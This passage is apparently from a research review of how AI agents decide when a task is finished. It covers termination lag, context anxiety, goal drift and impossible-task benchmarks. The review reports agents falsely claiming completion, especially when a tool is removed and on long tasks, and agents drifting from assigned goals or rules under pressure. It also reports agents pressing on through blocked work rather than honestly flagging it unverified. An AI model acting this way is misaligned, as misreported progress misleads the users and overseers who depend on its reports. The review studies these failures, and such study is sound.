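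At the agent's first passing self-test, they also added a short question asking whether it would submit now. It agreed in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it carried on, the patch already passed the hidden tests. These cases are weak evidence of what the model believed, because it mostly issued its next test command instead of answering.

A fresh copy of the same model, shown only the issue, the patch and the passing test, also recommended more work on 160 of 272 patches that were already correct. Following its recommendations saved 14.0% of the cost, compared with 20.8% for the twice-passed rule on the same runs.

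Training worked better. The researchers took Qwen3.6-27B's own runs on 115 tasks and cut each one where the twice-passed rule would have stopped it. They then fine-tuned the model to submit at the cut and, at earlier points, to do what the agent had actually done next. The training data had 215 examples of stopping and 896 of continuing, labeled using only the agent's own tests.

They tested the trained model on 256 other tasks, with no stopping rule in the harness. On average over six repetitions of the training, it cost 30.0% less than the original model, and the share of issues it resolved was 1.2 points lower. Individual repetitions ranged from 3.1 points lower to 1.2 points higher, and they again could not rule out a loss of more than two points.

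Three controls suggest that the model had learned to respond to passing tests, not just to finish sooner:

- Training on the same runs without any stopping examples saved nothing.
- With stopping examples at random earlier points, the model gave up almost immediately and resolved 2.2% of issues.
- With stopping examples at realistic times but away from a passing test, it resolved 14.6 points fewer issues than the properly trained model.

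However, the trained agents didn't copy the rule perfectly. They submitted without any passing self-test more often than the original model did, so in some runs their standard for stopping was laxer than the original rule.

An agent trained this way also picks up the rule's faults. In SWE-agent, the trained model cut cost by 56.9% but resolved 3.2 percentage points fewer issues, about the same loss the rule itself would have caused on those tasks. The researchers then tried better labels that marked the stopping point as the first passing self-test where the hidden tests also passed, but the loss grew to 4.5 points. This may be because nothing in the agent's history distinguishes a pass on a correct patch from a pass on a wrong one, so the model learns to stop early without learning when that is safe.

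### Is the extra checking rational?

But further checks can be worthwhile for an agent that can't see the hidden tests. In the runs where Yang and colleagues detected a passing self-test, the hidden tests failed about 30% of the time.

The way researchers measure lag also makes checking look worse than it is. A check that leads the agent to fix a fault comes before the first correct patch, so it doesn't count as lag. Lag includes only the checks made when the patch was already correct, at least according to the hidden tests. If an agent checks ten patches and finds a fault in one, the other nine checks count as lag, even though it was sensible to check all ten.

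*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for this reply. It studied ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Language models marked the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, and the researchers replayed the run to that point and scored the result. The agents went on to check their work in 99.5% of cases. Had they stopped at their first complete solution, their accuracy would have been an average of 25.4 points lower.

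That doesn't justify unlimited checking. Luo and colleagues started counting before the agent had tested its solution, while the rules in *Done, But Still Working* apply only after a test has passed. The first round of checks can be very valuable even when later rounds are nearly worthless. In mini-SWE-agent, 25% to 34% of the runs that passed a self-test had a wrong patch at that point, but only 2% to 6% later turned a wrong patch into a right one.

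Waiting helped more often in SWE-agent. Each further pass on the same patch, up to the fourth, raised the share of resolved issues by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Each additional issue resolved this way took the equivalent of 0.8 to 8.4 million input tokens, or about $2.40 to $25 at an illustrative price of $3 per million. That might be worthwhile for a company that would otherwise pay a programmer to find and fix the fault, but perhaps not for someone running thousands of low-stakes tasks.

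So the twice-passed rule is probably close to right for Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent and probably stops too early for important work in SWE-agent. Improving the checks would help more than reducing their number. Luo and colleagues found that the agents detected 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired about half of those. The researchers then trained three smaller models on demonstrations in which a stronger model took over an attempt, checked it and repaired it. The trained models solved 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points more of the TerminalBench tasks.

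### Short repairs and long tasks

Most of the replayed tasks are small. In the benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used, the reference fix changes an average of 1.4 files and 2.1 functions. An agent can't cut its scope from 40 endpoints to 28 on a task that small.

Studies of longer tasks find many more premature claims of completion. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 tasks and scored the work every 30 minutes. When an agent claimed to be done, the harness checked the claim and resumed the run if the claim was wrong. GPT-6 Astra made its first claim after a median of seven minutes, but its successful runs took a median of 24 minutes to solve the task. Across all models, 42% of solutions came after the first hour.

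They also report that 92% of completion claims came from runs that never passed. That figure exaggerates how unreliable a typical claim is, because an agent can make dozens of claims in a failing run, while a correct claim ends the run.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) also reports early stopping on large engineering jobs. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 requests, with two to four hours allowed for each, and the agent has to build on its own earlier code. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, met every request in a chain in only 18.5% of its attempts. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking the work only against their own expectations.

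Termination lag can occur only in runs where the agent reached a correct patch, whereas the early stops on long tasks come from failed runs. The same agent could submit too soon when its tests miss a fault and keep working when there is no fault to find. The studies also used different models and harnesses, so it would be too simple to conclude that agents stop late on short tasks and early on long ones.

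### What a replay can't reveal about the standard

A replay shows when the agent stopped, but not whether its standard for stopping changed during the run. A lag of 18 steps could come from an agent that required ten clean checks from the start, or from one that would have accepted two at first and became stricter as it worked.

In the runs reported in *Done, But Still Working*, the agent declined to submit a patch after its first passing self-test and later submitted the identical patch. Its standard for finishing could have drifted, but it had usually run more tests in between, and an agent with a fixed rule such as "submit after several clean checks" would have behaved the same way.

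On one set of tasks, the same model averaged 93 steps in the SWE-agent harness and 51 in mini-SWE-agent. The tools and instructions differed from the first step, which suggests that they caused the gap, though the comparison doesn't rule out a change during the run in the model's standard for being finished.

Yang and colleagues used recorded runs to measure how closely their trained models followed the rule. They loaded the history up to each passing self-test and noted whether the model would submit, collecting 609 such decisions per model on one set of tasks. The same procedure would work for comparing a model's verdicts on one finished patch early and late in a run, which could help settle whether its standard drifts.

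## Experiments that change the stage of the work, the context or the budget

To find out what makes an agent stop, researchers can change one condition, such as the available tools or the number of steps left, and measure how much of the task is complete. If the agent's judgment of whether it has finished changes but the amount of completed work doesn't, the new condition probably caused the change.

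### Reporting progress at each stage

Wang and colleagues made agents report their progress throughout a task. They added one instruction to τ²-bench, a customer-support benchmark with a simulated customer, telling the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags. The tags meant that the agent still needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but had more to do, or had completed the task. To find the correct tag for each message, the researchers replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state. The state doesn't show whether the agent has enough information, so they accepted either "needs information" or "ready" until the agent had changed something.

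Eleven models ran the full set of telecom tasks, and four of them nearly always left out the tag. The models that supplied it included four generations of OpenAI models, which made their mistakes at different stages. The table shows the share of correct tags.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
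| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

Sol often wrapped its replies in a data format that hid the tag from the scoring program, and Astra always did. The table gives their scores with the wrapper removed. The models also ran with different reasoning settings, so differences between model generations may not fully explain the trend.

Mid-task accuracy fell further as the work went on. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the correct tag in 30.5% of messages in the first fifth of the mid-task stretch and 5.1% in the last fifth, although the correct tag was the same throughout. This fall doesn't establish drift towards finishing early, which would show up as a rise during the run in tags marking the work as complete. In the five models that did worst mid-task, only 10% to 18% of the wrong tags did so, while 82% to 90% named a stage the agent had already passed. GPT-4.1,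 GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 got every mid-task report wrong in 44% to 67% of the runs with at least two such reports. In those runs the agent was wrong from its first mid-task report, which is closer to mismatch than to drift.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 had the opposite weakness. They were right in 74% to 100% of mid-task reports but only 48% to 64% of reports after completion, and every wrong tag at completion named an earlier stage. They may have been waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem was solved. Excluding tasks that end with a transfer to a human, Astra had 42 chances to report completion before the customer wrote something like "it works now", and Gemini had 19, but neither ever did so. This is only an association, based on keywords in the customer's messages. Waiting for confirmation would still be a sensible standard for an agent that can't see the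 benchmark's check. It is stricter than the benchmark's standard, and nothing suggests that it became stricter during the run.

### Distance from the instructions

If a model gradually forgot its instructions, it should do worst at the end of a task. Live conversations are a poor test of this because each agent creates its own history and reaches the stages at different times. Wang and colleagues therefore built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support. Every model gets the same history up to a checkpoint, and the researchers decide the correct response before the model answers. Four checkpoints require a progress tag: waiting for information, ready to act, one step done, and everything done. At a fifth, the model should call a tool and give no tag.

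Six of the seven models in the main test were significantly more accurate at the end of the task than at earlier checkpoints, by 29 to 89 percentage points. The exception was GPT-5.5, whose 4-point gap was within the margin of error. Qwen3.5-35B responded correctly at 2.9% of checkpoints with one step done and 97.9% with every step done.

The last checkpoint is farthest from the instructions, so simple decay with distance can't explain the pattern. But the scripts are short, so they don't rule out decay over hundreds of steps.

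The mid-task failures in StageIF also had a different cause from those in τ²-bench. The models mostly left out the tag, or called the next tool when they should have reported first, and seldom named the wrong stage. Much of the collapse therefore came from models not reporting at all, so it is weak evidence of what they considered finished.

Wang and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the model the true stage closed at most about a sixth of the gap in the six affected models, and a reminder at the end of the history raised accuracy by at most 9.3 points. Turning on a reasoning mode changed accuracy by between −12.5 and +7.5 points, while the gaps were 52 points or more. The models followed a simpler instruction, to put a marker on the final reply and nowhere else, 99% of the time.

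### Taking away the means to continue

One change to the scripted tasks had a large effect on what the models called finished. The researchers prepared two versions of the checkpoint at which only the first of two steps was done. In the ordinary version, the model had the tool for the second step and was responsible for using it. In the altered version, the tool was missing and a field in the data assigned the step to another system.

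The share of responses that falsely claimed completion rose from 6.2% in the ordinary version to 64.4% in the altered one. The experiment tested nine models, with more than 2,000 responses in each version, and the share rose in every model, by 9 to 88 percentage points. Part of the increase came from models reporting more often, since the share of responses with a tag rose from 30.7% to 75.8%. But the share of tags that claimed completion also rose, from about 20% to 85%.

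A fairly innocent explanation is that a model that reads "another system will handle this" may take "completed" to mean that it has nothing left to do, even though the instructions defined the word as meaning that the task is finished. A follow-up with eight models varied the conditions separately. Removing the tool and assigning the step to another system each increased false claims, so the reassignment isn't the whole explanation. Removing the tool also produced more correct reports, because the models reported more often overall.

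In a separate set of responses that had wrongly claimed completion, the researchers repeated the question 820 times, and all 820 answers claimed completion again. When they deleted the wrong tag from the history before asking again, at most 0.6% of any model's answers were correct.

This is good evidence that a model's judgment of the same unfinished work can depend on whether it is able to continue. The experiment compares two versions of one moment, not two moments in one run, so it doesn't yet show drift. But tools do fail partway through real runs. If the migration agent loses access to the test server at endpoint 30, that may be a good reason to stop, but it doesn't justify calling the remaining endpoints migrated. If the agent starts doing so, its standard has drifted.

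### How the harness reads the signal

Wang and colleagues also measured how the outcome changes when a harness relies on these reports. They ran each of eight models 72 times per design and judged success by the state of the environment.

In the marker design, the harness ended the run when the model gave the "completed" tag or sent a message with no tag. Agents finished 40.8% of tasks in this design and 53.8% in the no-tool-call design, which needed no tags, a difference of 13 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 19). Premature claims of completion ended only 1.6% of the marker runs, while missing tags ended 22.7%.

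The results varied widely between models. Of the 75 extra successes in the no-tool-call design, 49 came from Qwen3.5-35B, which finished 2 of its 72 tasks with markers and 51 without. Excluding that model reduces the difference to about 5 points. Qwen3.5-122B did 25 points worse without markers. The marker runs also had extra instructions about reporting, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the stopping rule.

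In a third design, the harness checked the state of the environment and sent the model a message to continue if steps remained. With one wording, the agents finished 40.8% of tasks, no better than with markers. With an added instruction to use default values for any missing details, they finished 81.1%. Keeping the agent running was of limited use while it still acted as if it needed an answer from the user.

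### A larger budget

Another useful test is to give an agent more steps when they can't help. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked agents questions that required two facts, and gave them a small knowledge base to search and a limit of eight actions, including the answer. In one condition the search tool failed completely, returning only paragraphs from other questions.

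To check whether the agents noticed the failed results, the researchers copied the conversation before each action, asked in the copy whether the last result was useful, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the run. The models called the failed results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five such judgements in a row, five of the seven models answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one. When the harness forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory.

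The basic prompt didn't mention the action limit or that unanswered questions counted as wrong, so continuing might have been reasonable. A second prompt included both, showed a countdown and allowed answers from memory. Three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) now usually answered, and most of their answers came on the last permitted action. The researchers then doubled the limit. The table shows the median action at which agents answered when the source had failed.

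| Condition | Limit of 8 | Limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Three small models, told the limit | 8 | 16 |
| Qwen3-32B, told the limit | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B, forced to answer after five useless results | 6 | 6 |

When only the limit changed, the small models made about twice as many tool calls but had no more success. This is good evidence that the limit determined when they stopped. Qwen3-32B moved its answers by only one step, but it also made 46% more calls for no gain.

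Answering at the deadline can be sensible because an unanswered question scores nothing, but waiting until then is harder to justify when each search loses points. The small models still waited when the prompt set a penalty of 0.05 points per search call, against 1 point for a correct answer.

A log of one such run might look like drift, because the agent rejects a guess for 15 steps and accepts it on the sixteenth. In fact the agent may have followed one rule throughout, which was to search until the countdown ran out. Changing the limit exposes that rule. Zhang and colleagues also devised a measure that holds the step constant:

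Δ = P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one judged useful)

The two probabilities come from the same step, so an agent that decides when to stop based only on the number of steps taken scores zero. An agent that gives up on a source after a long run of bad results scores above zero. The four open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02 with the basic prompt, so an unbroken run of useless results did not make them more likely to answer. The negative scores may be partly reasonable, since an agent that has found something useful has more reason to answer.

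Instructing the models in the prompt to answer after five useless results in a row had a limited effect. Llama-3.1-8B scored +0.09 and Qwen3-32B +0.08, while the other two stayed negative. When the harness enforced the rule by removing every option except answering, all four scored between +0.33 and +0.37. Those higher scores are expected from the way the rule works, but success also rose by 2.6 to 6.4 points in those models and by 9.7 in Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over six conditions that included working and recovering sources. The failures were artificial, and most of the tests used small models that are well behind current ones. Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest model tested, partly took the evidence into account without any help.

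Extra steps can also appear to help when an agent only needed a second try. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that combine clinical evidence, took 42 attempts that had hit a cap of 40 messages and reran them with a cap of 80. Of the reruns, 35 finished, but 15 of those finished within 40 messages, so the old cap would have been enough for them. An experiment on budgets therefore needs repeated runs at the original limit as well as the new one.

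### More context, or less

As a run goes on, the number of steps and the length of the context grow together, so a decline late in a run could come from either. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separated the two by comparing runs with ordinary, padded and compressed contexts. Between 2 and 32 steps, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 per doubling of the number of steps with the ordinary context and by 0.40 with the padded one, a difference within the margin of error. With the compressed context, they fell faster, by 0.69 per doubling. The number of dependent steps therefore appears to matter more than the amount of text. These figures measure success at the task, not the decision to stop, and success would fall with more steps even if the error rate per step stayed constant.

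Changing the context can also change how much a model reasons. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) paused 58 partly completed runs and continued each one both with its original reasoning and with a condensed rewrite. Models reasoned less after the rewrite in 151 of 172 comparisons, with median reductions of 20% to 51% across models. The final answer was correct in 165 of 174 cases with the original reasoning and 166 with the rewrite. A drop in reasoning late in a run is therefore weak evidence that the agent has lowered its standard.

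Length alone doesn't explain the effect. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a longer context can shorten reasoning too, in a design that put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays in front of an unrelated problem. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.)

### Context anxiety

Context anxiety is when an agent wraps up early because it believes its context is running out. It is the best-known candidate for real criterion drift, since the agent would accept less complete work as the context fills. This lower standard is unjustified if the agent is wrong about how much context remains.

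The idea came from Cognition, which had to rebuild its coding agent, Devin, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025) notes that the model kept track of its context length and summarised aggressively near the end. According to fischerafael's *The model that learned to worry*, Cognition found that the model took shortcuts when it believed it was near the limit, and consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. Cognition's fix included switching on a version with a million-token context. This suggests that the perceived limit mattered, but it was not a controlled comparison.

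Anthropic saw the same behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 and found that compaction didn't fix it, so the company turned to context resets. Unlike compaction, a reset clears the context entirely, and the harness starts a new agent with a written handover of the current state and next steps. This takes extra time and tokens, and the new agent has only the information in the handover. A reset also changes several other things, including the amount of text and the wording of the task, so its success doesn't prove that a belief about the limit caused the behaviour.

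Anthropic dropped the resets with Claude Opus 4.5 and reported that the new model had "largely removed" the behaviour. However, the harness had also gained a planner, a separate evaluator and an agreed definition of done for each piece of work, any of which might have helped. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* provides a better comparison because it describes running Opus 4.5 in the same harness as Sonnet 4.5 and finding the behaviour gone. Neither account gives counts of early stops. Together they make it likely that the problem depended on the model, and unlikely that every agent has it when its context fills up.

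### Testing the anxiety explanation

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studied context anxiety using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. A puzzle with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the length of the answer is known in advance. Six models had to write out every move in a single reply, without tools. Other models then searched the six models' reasoning for statements that the answer would be too long to write.

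Such statements appeared in 73% of failures by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66% of those by DeepSeek R1, but in only 11% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that had made the term famous. Among replies from the same model on puzzles of the same size, accuracy was 15 points lower when the reasoning contained such a statement. Correct answers with such a statement were 54% longer than those without.

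These are correlations, and a model whose reasoning is going badly may both complain about length and fail. Complaints and failures also partly overlap, because a model that says the answer is too long to write will often not write it. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weak too. For replies with signs of anxiety, the model overestimated its token use by an average of 24%, and for other replies it underestimated by an average of 19%. But the researchers showed the model its finished solution and then asked how many tokens it contained, so a poor estimate doesn't show that the model expected too long an answer beforehand.

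The worry was correct in some cases. The hardest puzzle in *Lost in Context* exceeded the Claude models' token limit, according to the paper's own figures, although the paper treats every puzzle as within the models' limits. That puzzle has twelve discs and takes 4,095 moves. At about 25 tokens per move, the Claude models needed roughly 102,000 tokens for the answer alone, and their limit was 64,000. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 needed about 53,000 of their 60,000 tokens for the answer, which left fewer than 7,000 for reasoning.

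The researchers intervened by fine-tuning a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions whose reasoning showed no anxiety. They trained it on puzzles with an even number of discs and tested it on odd numbers. With seven discs, the share of replies that showed anxiety fell from 63% to 34%, but the model solved only two of 30 puzzles, up from one, so giving up early was not the main reason it failed on these puzzles. With five discs, that share fell from 28% to 12%, and the model solved 25 of 30 puzzles, up from 23.

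A control model, trained on correct solutions whether or not they showed anxiety, solved only 14 of the five-disc puzzles, which supports the idea that the filtering mattered. On small path-finding grids, which were not in the training, the original model solved one of 30, the filtered version nine and the control seven, so most of that gain came from training on correct solutions in general.

The detector adds more uncertainty. It flagged 21% of the replies that three human readers considered free of anxiety and missed 20% of those they considered anxious. The readers agreed with each other only moderately.

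Training can change the behaviour, but the researchers never varied how much room the models had or believed they had. The models also never had to decide when to end a long run of tool calls. The puzzle results are therefore weak evidence about drift in agents.

### Compacting early

The later paper *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) uses "context anxiety" differently, to mean compacting the context earlier than necessary. An agent that does this keeps working, so it hasn't stopped early or accepted less work as complete.

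Their experiment let four models choose when to summarise parts of their own history while they researched documents or built machine-learning systems. The standard prompt told them to consider compacting only once the context was 85% full. When the researchers removed that instruction, Kimi K3 first compacted with 29% of a 128,000-token budget in use, instead of about 84%. Claude Opus 5.5, which had almost never compacted with the instruction in place, began at 16%. This shows that the prompt strongly affects the timing, but not that the models feared running out of room. Kimi's training penalised long runs, for example, which may have taught it to use tokens sparingly.

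Compacting early had mixed results. Without the instruction, Kimi and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower than they did with ordinary compaction by the harness at budgets of 128,000 tokens and above. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 showed no comparable loss.

In the same study, the harness warned models with a budget of 64,000 tokens when their context was nearly full. Three of the four models mostly compacted and continued, but Opus 5.5 usually gave its final answer. At small budgets, it also scored lower than it did with ordinary compaction. Opus's behavior resembles what Anthropic saw in Sonnet 4.5, except that here the limit was real and the harness had announced it. Devoto and colleagues didn't compare the same runs with and without the warning, so Opus may have been ready to answer anyway.

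## Experiments on keeping the goal and on tasks that cannot be finished

An agent could stop at the wrong time because it is no longer pursuing its original goal. Halfway through the endpoint migration, for example, it might start rewriting the documentation and stop when that is done. Researchers call this goal drift, which is different from drift in the stopping criterion. If agents reliably keep their goals, goal drift can't explain most of the times they stop wrongly.

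### Trading stocks under pressure

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, set a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Each simulated quarter brought new prices and more money to invest, along with news articles and emails that pushed towards a competing goal, such as profit. None of the articles or emails told the agent to change its goal.

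The researchers scored drift by comparing the agent's purchases under pressure with those it made without pressure. For example, an agent that put 80% of its available money into low-emission stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to spend its whole budget on its "one and only goal", significantly reduced drift in every model.

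Another version of the experiment is closer to a stopping decision, because the agent had to recognise when an interim goal was complete. It had to pursue profit until the fund reached a set size, using a tool to look up the fund's size, and then return to low emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. When the researchers added pressure and asked the models at the end to state their goal, GPT-4o mini named the wrong one in a large majority of runs, while Sonnet never did.

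When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length, drift fell on nearly every measure, so distance from the instructions was not its main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift rose with the number of replaced replies. They suggest that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. The evidence for this is weak, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and an agent that copied the random text couldn't trade, which automatically gave it the maximum drift score.

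### Inheriting another agent's drift

These models are now very old. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) ran the same simulation for 30 quarters with GPT-4o mini and five later models. GPT-4o mini drifted, while the later models showed zero or near-zero drift.

The later models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but pursued it imperfectly. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the right goal. In a harder version, with a 32-quarter interim phase in the history, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters.

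In that harder version, most of the models that fell short still recognised the current goal. They invested new money in the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited, although the prompt told them to count existing holdings as part of the budget. A migration agent that behaved this way would migrate endpoints 29 to 40 correctly but leave its predecessor's faulty ones in place.

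Some of this was probably criterion mismatch, where the model misunderstood the goal, rather than drift. GPT-5-mini kept to the goal consistently when the prompt mentioned existing holdings and struggled when it didn't. The effect also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, nearly all the later models returned to the goal after taking over a drifting run under pressure.

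There is some evidence of drift in coding too, though it concerns a rule about how to do the work. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 successive programming requests and a standing rule, and the code contained comments with arguments against the rule. In one setting, the rule was to put speed ahead of a security check, and the comments contained arguments for security. GPT-5 mini broke the rule increasingly often, and in every run by the ninth request. When the rule was to put security first and the comments contained arguments for speed, the model hardly drifted.

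The requests came in random order, so the later ones were not simply harder. But the comments accumulated during the run, and some reported objections from auditors or lawyers. An agent might reasonably treat those objections as new information, so it is hard to say how much of the change was unjustified.

### Builds that last for hours

Those experiments were designed to tempt agents away from their goals. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) looked for goal drift in long runs without that pressure. Four agents started with an empty folder and built browser games from a set of 108 written specifications. The median build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the agent. The average run used about 1,000 model calls, and the harness compacted the context several times.

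The researchers divided each run into four quarters and sampled up to eight actions, such as edits or commands, from each quarter. A reviewing model then judged whether each action still served the task, with any changes approved during the run, and whether it followed the agent's original plan.

Over full runs, 96% to 100% of the agents' actions served the task. Kimi K3 had the lowest figure. On the largest tasks, it did worst in the first quarter of the run, when 84.5% of its actions served the task. If the agents had been gradually forgetting what they were building, the last quarter should have been the worst. Most of Kimi K3's lapses over full runs were breaches of working rules, such as starting to code when it was supposed to be planning.

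One model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did follow its plan less closely late in the run. On the largest tasks, 100% of its sampled actions followed the plan in each of the first two quarters, 96.2% in the third and 91.4% in the last. All of its sampled actions still served the task. Nearly all of the work outside the plan was useful, and much of it was for features approved after the agent had written the plan. Bai and colleagues call this adaptation, which seems right.

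The method would catch an agent that switched to a different task, but it could easily miss a lower standard for finishing. The sample covered about 8% of actions and left out steps that only planned, waited or coordinated. It came from finished builds, so it gives little evidence about runs that an agent abandoned. The reviewers were also models. Two reviews of the same action agreed 92.3% of the time on whether it served the task, but nearly every label was positive, so much of that agreement could be chance. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.443, where 1 is perfect.

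More importantly, careless work on the right game still counts as serving the task. GLM-5.3 scored 100% for keeping to the task, but its games scored 51.2 out of 100 in functional tests, the lowest of the four agents. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra had nearly equal functional scores, at 59.8 and 59.4, but players strongly preferred Astra's games.

The agents had the same goal, but they also relied on very different evidence that they had met it. Kimi used 63.5% of its debugging commands for type checks and isolated unit tests, which can pass even if the game never appears on a screen. Astra used nearly 90% of its debugging commands for full builds, integration tests and live browser checks, which can expose a badly placed camera or controls that don't respond. The agents ran in different harnesses, so the comparison doesn't prove that better checks made better games.

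### Fewer checks near the end

Criterion drift might produce a decline in checking. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found such a decline in a benchmark of 98 development goals, called milestones, from seven open-source projects. The agent works through a project's milestones in one continuing codebase, where its earlier mistakes remain unless it repairs them. Finishing some milestones unlocks others.

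The average number of test runs per milestone generally rose until the project was about 70% to 80% complete, then fell in the final tenth. The agent could have become less careful as it neared the end, but there are several other possible explanations.

The number of test runs doesn't measure how much the agent tested, since one command can run a single test or the whole suite. The last milestones are different tasks from the earlier ones and may need less testing. Some agents gave up early near the end, which would reduce all activity, including testing. In runs by Claude Opus 4.6, errors in earlier code often kept the benchmark's later tests from running, and those errors may have blocked the agent's own tests too. An agent can also keep the same standard and reasonably run fewer checks once further checks and repairs are less likely to help.

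More testing didn't always go with better work either. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tested heavily, and GPT-5.2-Codex, which rarely tested, both scored below agents that tested moderately. Agents that repeatedly edited the same files with little testing in between had the worst results.

Damage to existing features explains the fall in scores over a project better than declining care does. Models that scored above 80% on isolated milestones reached at most 38% when they had to build on their own code. They kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate, but they also broke existing ones, and the damage accumulated. To show that the standard had dropped as well, Deng and colleagues would have needed to record what test results each agent accepted before submitting a milestone, and whether it accepted weaker ones later.

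### Tasks that become impossible

An agent's decision to stop is easier to judge when the experimenter knows that the agent can't finish. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, built ImpasseBench for this purpose. They took 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and added twelve kinds of fault to the agent's working environment, wherever each could apply. Eight models produced 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps.

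The right response depends on the fault:

- Six are persistent barriers, such as a read-only file system, which only outside help can remove. The agent should report the problem and stop.
- Three block testing but leave some useful coding possible. The agent should save its work and say what it couldn't verify.
- Two are temporary and clear up if the agent tries again.
- In the last, the reported bug is already absent. The agent should check this, report it and change nothing.

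A fixed step limit can't distinguish persistence from stubbornness here because agents run into the same fault at different times, so the researchers marked the step in each run at which the agent had seen enough evidence that the task couldn't be finished. If an administrator account owns the source files, for example, a refused edit isn't enough. The agent must also have seen who owns the files or failed to change their permissions. If a software package is missing, it must have tried and failed to install it. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) uses a similar decision point for tasks that look possible until a hidden obstacle appears.

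Further effort may still be useful after this mark. If the environment stops responding, the evidence counts as sufficient after three failed calls in a row, because the temporary version of that fault recovers after two. However, a real outage might clear on the fourth attempt. Continuing for a few steps past the mark may be sensible, but continuing for dozens is harder to defend.

Under persistent barriers, agents gathered sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, after about seven and a half steps on average. In 33.5% of runs, they continued until the budget ran out, and in every one of those they had already gathered the evidence. They could have finished honestly by calling the completion tool, marking the work as unverified and explaining why.

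The models differed widely in how often they hit a limit, as the table shows. Hitting a limit nearly always meant using all 80 steps, though three replies in a row without a tool call also ended a run.

| Model | Ordinary tasks solved | Limit hit, ordinary tasks | Limit hit, persistent barriers | Same, with escalation option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
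| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 2.9% | 40.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 1.0% | 48.8% | 12.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 4.9% | 90.4% | 25.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 1.0% | 87.1% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Skill at repairing code doesn't explain which models stopped in blocked runs. Qwen3-Coder 30B solved the fewest ordinary tasks, but it ended 96.5% of its blocked runs by reporting that the work was unverified. Haiku solved more ordinary tasks but ended only 3.3% of its blocked runs this way.

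The models that carried on also differed in how often they repeated commands. When the environment stopped responding early in the run, 79.3% of Kimi's calls after the evidence mark exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 5.9% for Haiku, which mostly issued new commands. A harness that checked only for repeated commands would therefore detect the problem in Kimi but miss it in Haiku.

Agents did especially badly when the bug they were asked to fix was already absent. Only 10.7% of these runs ended with the agent reporting the mismatch and leaving the code unchanged. The task was in effect complete before the agents began, but they apparently gave more weight to the request for a fix than to the evidence that none was needed.

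### An option to hand the task back

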